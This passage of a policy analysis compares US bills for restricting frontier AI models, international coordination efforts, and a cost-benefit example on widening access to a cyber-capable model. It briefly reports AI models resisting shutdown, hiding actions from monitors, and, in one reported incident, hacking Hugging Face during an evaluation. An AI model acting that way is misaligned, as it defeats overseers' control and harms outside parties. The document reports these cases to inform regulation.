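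However, the Secretary could act before making the full finding. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and the developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too imminent. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The developer would see the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to justify the order. But the Secretary could pick the hearing officer, so the developer might be appealing to the same department that shut down its model.

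Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except for claims that the law itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. An order similar to the June suspension of Fable 5, which lasted 18 days, could end before a final order was issued, and no court could ever examine its reasons. The public might not see them either, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. Congress would get a copy of the provisional order within three days. The bill could close most of this gap by requiring publication of a redacted version of each provisional order and allowing a quick court challenge.

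Other parts of the bill would have helped in June. Each order must state what would end it and, if the developer can fix the problem, how. The Secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or channels instead of shutting out everyone. An application to lift an order must get an answer within 14 days.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, a limit that Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) presents as binding on every federal actor. But the limit applies only when officials give that reason. A Commerce Secretary who instead said that foreign access to a model harmed national security might still be able to use export law and avoid the hearing and deadlines. Officials would then face fewer safeguards when their case was weaker. Congress could prevent this by applying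 the same procedure to any order that takes a frontier model away from the general public on safety or security grounds.

Another problem with the definition of risk is that it excludes harm from information people can already find only if they can find it outside an AI model. Anthropic's main defence in June was that competing models could find the same flaws. The exclusion wouldn't cover that defence, although Anthropic could still argue that help from a rival's public model is "publicly available" under another part of the definition. Congress should settle whether to compare a model's risk with what other AI models provide or only with non-AI sources, since the choice could decide the case.

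The Kill Switch Act applies to models that have already misbehaved. A "covered incident" includes a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. A jailbreak that nobody has yet used would probably not qualify. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a broader power than the bill's text does, covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

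It is unclear whether the bill would cover even the incident that drew attention to it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that Lieu and Moran introduced it days after news that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. The bill excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI said the models were taking part in an internal evaluation. CISA could reasonably argue that the test ended when the models reached another company's systems, but the bill's text should make that clear. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the same incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models to that bill.

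A developer could challenge a Kill Switch order in the federal appeals court in Washington without waiting for a final order, which is better than what the FRONTIER Act offers. The developer would first have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would count as denied. But the order would stay in force throughout and would have no expiry date. A good law could combine the FRONTIER Act's deadlines with the Kill Switch bill's early access to a court.

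Neither House bill creates a routine review before release, so the 30-day review and previews like that of GPT-5.6 would still depend on developers agreeing to them. The Senate draft could go further by allowing releases to be blocked and requiring developers to design against catastrophic risks. In September, negotiators were still arguing about who should run the tests. The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire private assessors licensed by the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out, about a different framework, that with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent. It also warns that a required test has little force if the developer can release anyway when the testers miss a deadline. If a release date takes effect automatically, the testers therefore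 need enough staff to finish on time.

Employees could help outsiders check both companies and officials, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. ARI also criticises the bill for overriding state safeguards. Trahan's summary lists California's SB 53 and laws in New York and Illinois among the state laws it would override.

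None of these proposals was close to being settled by late November. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July. Subramanyam had hoped for a committee vote in September. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and said the full text would follow, so the terms of the July bill may change. The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and Cruz had cancelled one committee session on the subject.

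### Coordination between countries

A decision can be consistent within one country but still treat users in other countries inconsistently. In June, foreign Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 because of an American order that their own governments had no part in. Governments could avoid some of these problems by warning each other before they suspend a model, accepting each other's test results, and agreeing on how foreign defenders qualify for access.

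The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a modest start. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

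The alerts may be the most useful part. OpenAI has now promised to share news of incidents like the Medicare breach, but without a deadline, Australia could again wait months to hear about one. A requirement to warn the affected government within, say, three days would be easy to check.

Britain wants a broader agreement than the Paris Call. On 30 November, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. The compact could therefore bring in the countries missing from the Paris Call, but it may have to be vague for both the United States and China to sign. Business Quarter reports that Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before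 a dedicated British AI law, so for now Britain would be asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own law doesn't require.

Disagreement over definitions could delay any agreement with real obligations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that countries and American states still disagree on key terms and on which models to cover, and that such details have often blocked legislation.

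Governments can still cooperate on a particular model without a common definition. The American and British testing institutes could publish a joint summary of their results while each government kept its own rules about release. If one government then delayed the model and the other didn't, people could at least see whether they disagreed about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

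## Comparing the three options in a worked example

The case below is invented, and every number in it is an assumption. It resembles the April 2026 dispute, when Anthropic wanted to expand access to Mythos Preview from about 50 users to 120, but it isn't an estimate of what that expansion would have done.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Organisations that already use the restricted model | 50 |
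| Organisations asking to join | 70 |
| Time until rivals match the model | 6 months |
| Serious flaws each newcomer fixes | 20 a month |
| Chance that an unfixed flaw causes a loss | 1% |
| Size of that loss | $5 million |
| Chance that a newcomer leaks access | 0.2% a month |
| Cost of the first leak | $1 billion |

The calculation stops after six months, on the assumption that attackers can then get an equally capable model elsewhere.

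### Benefit and expected cost

The benefit of expansion is the loss that the newcomers' repairs prevent:

users × flaws fixed per month × months × chance of a loss × size of the loss

70 × 20 × 6 × 1% × $5 million = $420 million

The expected cost is the chance of at least one leak, multiplied by what a leak costs. Seventy newcomers for six months make 420 user-months, and the chance of getting through all of them without a leak is 0.998⁴²⁰, or about 43%:

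(1 − 0.998⁴²⁰) × $1 billion ≈ $569 million

The expected cost of expansion therefore exceeds its benefit by $149 million. Now suppose the government imposes conditions, such as physical security keys and daily account checks, that halve the leak rate to 0.1%. The expected cost falls to about $343 million, which is $77 million less than the benefit. But if the conditions cost each newcomer more than $1.1 million, they cancel out that gain.

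If rivals are three months away, the benefit halves to $210 million. The expected cost is $343 million without the conditions and $190 million with them, so expansion still passes only with the conditions, when the benefit exceeds the expected cost by $20 million.

A government could also admit the newcomers but limit what they can do with the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a real example, in which business customers run Mythos 5 inside a product that scans their code and suggests patches. We can assume that newcomers limited to scanning would fix 10 flaws a month instead of 20, and that the chance of a $1 billion leak would be 0.02% a month instead of 0.2%, because a thief could still scan stolen code but couldn't use the model freely.

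| Plan | Net result, rivals 6 months away | Net result, rivals 3 months away |
|---|---|---|
| Expand now, no new conditions | −$149 million | −$133 million |
| Expand now, with conditions | +$77 million | +$20 million |
| Delay two months to set up conditions, then expand | +$36 million | +$2 million |
| Expand now, scanning only | +$129 million | +$64 million |
| Limit access to the existing 50 | 0 | 0 |

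Limiting access scores zero because it is the baseline for the other options. Delaying is better than expanding without conditions, but it loses the repairs that the newcomers could have made in the first two months, so there is no reason to wait if the conditions are ready on the first day.

### Which assumptions decide the result

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising proposals, recommends working out "switching values", the values at which an assumption would reverse the choice. If rivals are six months away, the switching value of the leak rate for full access is about 0.13% a month. An official only needs to know whether the actual rate is above or below that, but even this is hard to establish, because 50 users could easily go several months without a leak at either 0.1% or 0.2%.

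The repair rate matters about as much. With the conditions in place, each newcomer must fix at least 17 serious flaws a month for expansion to pass. The Treasury tells officials to reduce forecast benefits to correct for optimism, and a cut of about 18% would eliminate the gain.

Mosk provides some evidence on the repair rate by comparing 13 companies that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. Each company with access published about 23 more high-impact flaws a month than expected from the comparison, which is close to the assumed 20. But the 13 include very large companies such as Microsoft and Google, and most newcomers would have less code and fewer engineers.

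The result also depends on the comparison group. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, disclosures of all kinds rose by only about 40%, or roughly 12 a month per company. However, that comparison ends in May, before the largest increases. At 12 flaws a month, the newcomers in the example would prevent $252 million of losses, and full access would fail even with the conditions.

The 1% chance of a loss is harder to check. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 companies' published flaws within a month. Mosk found that this share then fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Attackers evidently made little use of the additional flaws. Either defenders fixed them in time or attackers would never have found them, and the repairs prevented losses only in the first case. If the true chance is 0.5%, the benefit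 of full access halves to $210 million and expansion fails with or without conditions, but the scanning plan would still pass by $24 million.

The assumption about rivals could also be too generous, since British testers found GPT-5.5 comparable to the early version of Mythos Preview within a month of its launch.

### Adding a rare financial crisis

If a leak also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a financial crisis that costs another $100 billion, the expected cost of full access with conditions, with rivals six months away, rises by $34 million (34.3% × 0.1% × $100 billion). Expansion still passes by $43 million. If the chance is 1 in 200, the expected cost rises by $172 million and expansion fails. The result changes at about 1 in 450, and nobody has the data to tell 1 in 200 from 1 in 1,000.

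The $43 million average also describes none of the things that could happen:

- There is a 65.7% chance of no leak and a gain of $420 million.
- There is a 34.3% chance of a leak without a crisis and a net loss of $580 million.
- There is about a 1 in 2,900 chance of a crisis and a net loss of more than $100 billion.

An official who approved 100 plans like this would have about a 97% chance of never seeing the crisis, and might conclude that the warnings had been exaggerated. Giving a range of outcomes doesn't help much either, because confidence intervals often miss rare, extreme losses, as HM Treasury warns. Here, a 99% range would stop at the $580 million loss and leave out the crisis.

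*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the general point that when losses have a long tail, the average loss is a poor measure of the danger. Insurers face the same problem. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), spreading risk stops working when a single loss can dwarf all the others, because each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums.

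Federal guidance gives American officials little help with this. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) called the 2003 guidance vague on catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The government replaced that guidance in 2023, but the White House (2025) ordered officials to bring the 2003 version back.

A possible catastrophe can favour admitting the newcomers, because unfixed flaws can cause one too. If each of the 8,400 flaws that the newcomers would have fixed had a 1 in 10 million chance of starting the same crisis, that risk would add $84 million to the expected cost of turning them away, compared with the $34 million that the crisis adds to the cost of admitting them.

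It is more useful to look for a plan that does reasonably well whichever guess is right. Scanning-only access has an 8% chance of a leak, compared with 34% for full access with conditions, and it still passes unless a leak has more than about a 1 in 60 chance of causing the crisis. An official could therefore choose it without settling whether that chance is 1 in 200 or 1 in 1,000.

### What the calculation leaves out

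In the example, the first leak costs $1 billion and later leaks cost nothing, so a developer could get a bad plan approved by making it bigger. Expanding to 70 newcomers without conditions fails, but expanding to 140 would pass, with a benefit of $840 million and an expected cost of $814 million. If every leak cost $1 billion, expansion without conditions would fail at any size, and expansion with conditions would exactly break even.

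It also assumes that the existing 50 users never leak. If they leak at the same 0.2% rate, the chance of a leak within six months is already 45%. Adding 70 users raises it to 76%, so the expansion adds only $312 million to the expected cost and passes without conditions. That is a poor reason to skip the conditions, though, because imposing them on the existing 50 alone would cut the expected cost by $192 million.

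The calculation treats each user's leak as independent, but leaks can be correlated, meaning they have a shared cause. For example, outsiders can get in through a shared contractor, as they reportedly did in April.

Correlation can make the calculated risk look smaller. If all 70 newcomers relied on one login supplier and could leak only together, the chance of a leak in six months would fall from 57% to 1.2%. But that failure could expose 70 organisations' unfixed flaws at once, and might cost far more than $1 billion. An official should therefore ask which suppliers the applicants share, and estimate separately what would happen if a shared supplier failed.

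The calculation adds everyone's losses together, so it hides unequal access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the defensive advantage goes to those who can get, afford and operate the most capable systems. In the example, organisations without access get none of the model's direct benefit, but a leak could harm them as much as anyone.

HM Treasury's guidance gives more weight to losses that fall on poorer households. Under its formula, a $1 loss to a household with half the median income counts as about $2.50. If such households bore a fifth of the cost of a leak, and the benefits went to people on average incomes, the expected cost of full access with conditions would rise from $343 million to $443 million and the plan would fail.

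Some companies without access to a model can benefit when outside researchers turn their attention to them. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on the code of companies with Mythos reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. This shift helps an excluded company only if its code interests researchers and it can fix the flaws they report.

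More elaborate models cover some of the other gaps. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a defender and an attacker race to patch or exploit the same flaws, and the developer decides when each gets the new AI model. Giving it to the defender first works better than releasing it to both or withholding it from both, because the defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker. If both have the better model, the attacker still has the shorter path. The game has only one defender, so a developer can't use it to choose between admitting 50 organisations and admitting 120.

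*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reaches a less settled answer because it allows for attackers obtaining substitutes elsewhere and counts the wider benefits of open release. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, and controlled access in 18.3%. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32.3% with a wider one. These shares show how much such a model's recommendation depends on the assumptions chosen, and they are not probabilities.

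Commey also shows why the length of a head start is a poor guide to its value. If, on average, defenders need two years to put protection in place and attackers need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of working. The worked example avoids this problem by assuming that every repair counts from the month a newcomer makes it.

### Effects on each group

HM Treasury says that effects on national security are generally impossible to express in money, and that no single figure is enough to choose an option. An official should therefore set the calculation beside a plain account of who gains and who loses:

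| | Expand | Limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Gains sales and feedback; has more accounts to check | Has fewer accounts to check; may lose customers to rivals | Gets sales later; has time to improve its checks |
| Admitted users | Newcomers can search their own code; earlier users lose some of their lead | Keep their lead and carry on patching | Carry on patching; keep their lead until the delay ends |
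| Those left out | Get safer shared software; a leak could harm them | Rely on other people's patches or weaker models | The same as under a limit, but can plan if they know the end date |
| Public | Uses services with fewer flaws; faces a higher chance of a leak | Faces a lower chance of a leak; more flaws stay open | Gains if people use the time for repairs or safeguards |
| Government | Has more applicants to vet and more reports to handle | Has less vetting to do; faces more complaints of favouritism | Has time to test and warn; must finish before rivals catch up |
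| Evidence that should change the choice | Someone leaks access, or newcomers don't fix what they find | Rivals match the model, or applicants prove they can patch quickly and protect their accounts | The work finishes early, or nobody is doing it |

Organizations that are given access to a model may not use it. In June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, reported that technology leaders at US agencies had no clear direction on how to get Mythos or use it. New organizations in that position would add to the risk of a leak and fix almost nothing. Funding can also help those without access, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that patch open-source software.

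### A decision record

Commey recommends that a release memorandum list the people affected, the evidence for each estimate and the events that would reopen the decision. The one-page record below does this. Its right-hand column contains entries for the invented case, which an official would replace with their own.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version tested | Model X, the version due for release |
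| Request | Admit 70 organisations to a group of 50 |
| Decision | Admit all 70 for code scanning only |
| End date | Day 60, unless officials renew it with reasons |
| Best model attackers can already use, and date checked | Model Y, checked on day 1 |
| Time until attackers have an equal model | 6 months; 3 months in the low estimate |
| Expected benefit | $210 million (assumes 10 repairs per newcomer a month) |
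| Chance and expected cost of a leak | 8%; $81 million (assumes a 0.02% monthly rate) |
| Most doubtful number, and result if it is wrong | Chance that an unfixed flaw causes a loss; at 0.5%, the plan still passes by $24 million |
| Worst outcome if we act, and if we don't | A leak starts a financial crisis; an unfixed flaw starts one |
| Who gains, and who bears the risk | Newcomers and their customers gain; everyone with unpatched software bears the risk |
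| Suppliers that applicants share | One login company serves 40 of the 70 |
| Other options, and why we rejected them | Full access: fails if newcomers fix only 12 flaws a month. Delay: loses two months of repairs. Limit: leaves 4,200 flaws open |
| Conditions | Security keys and daily account checks, for the existing 50 as well |
| What would reopen the decision early | A leak; an equal open-weight model; a sharp fall in the cost of running rival models; a way round the scanning limit; fewer than 5 repairs per newcomer in the first month |
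| Official responsible, and route of appeal | Name; independent reviewer, who replies within 10 days |
| What we publish, and when | Decision and reasons now; details of flaws once users have installed the patches |
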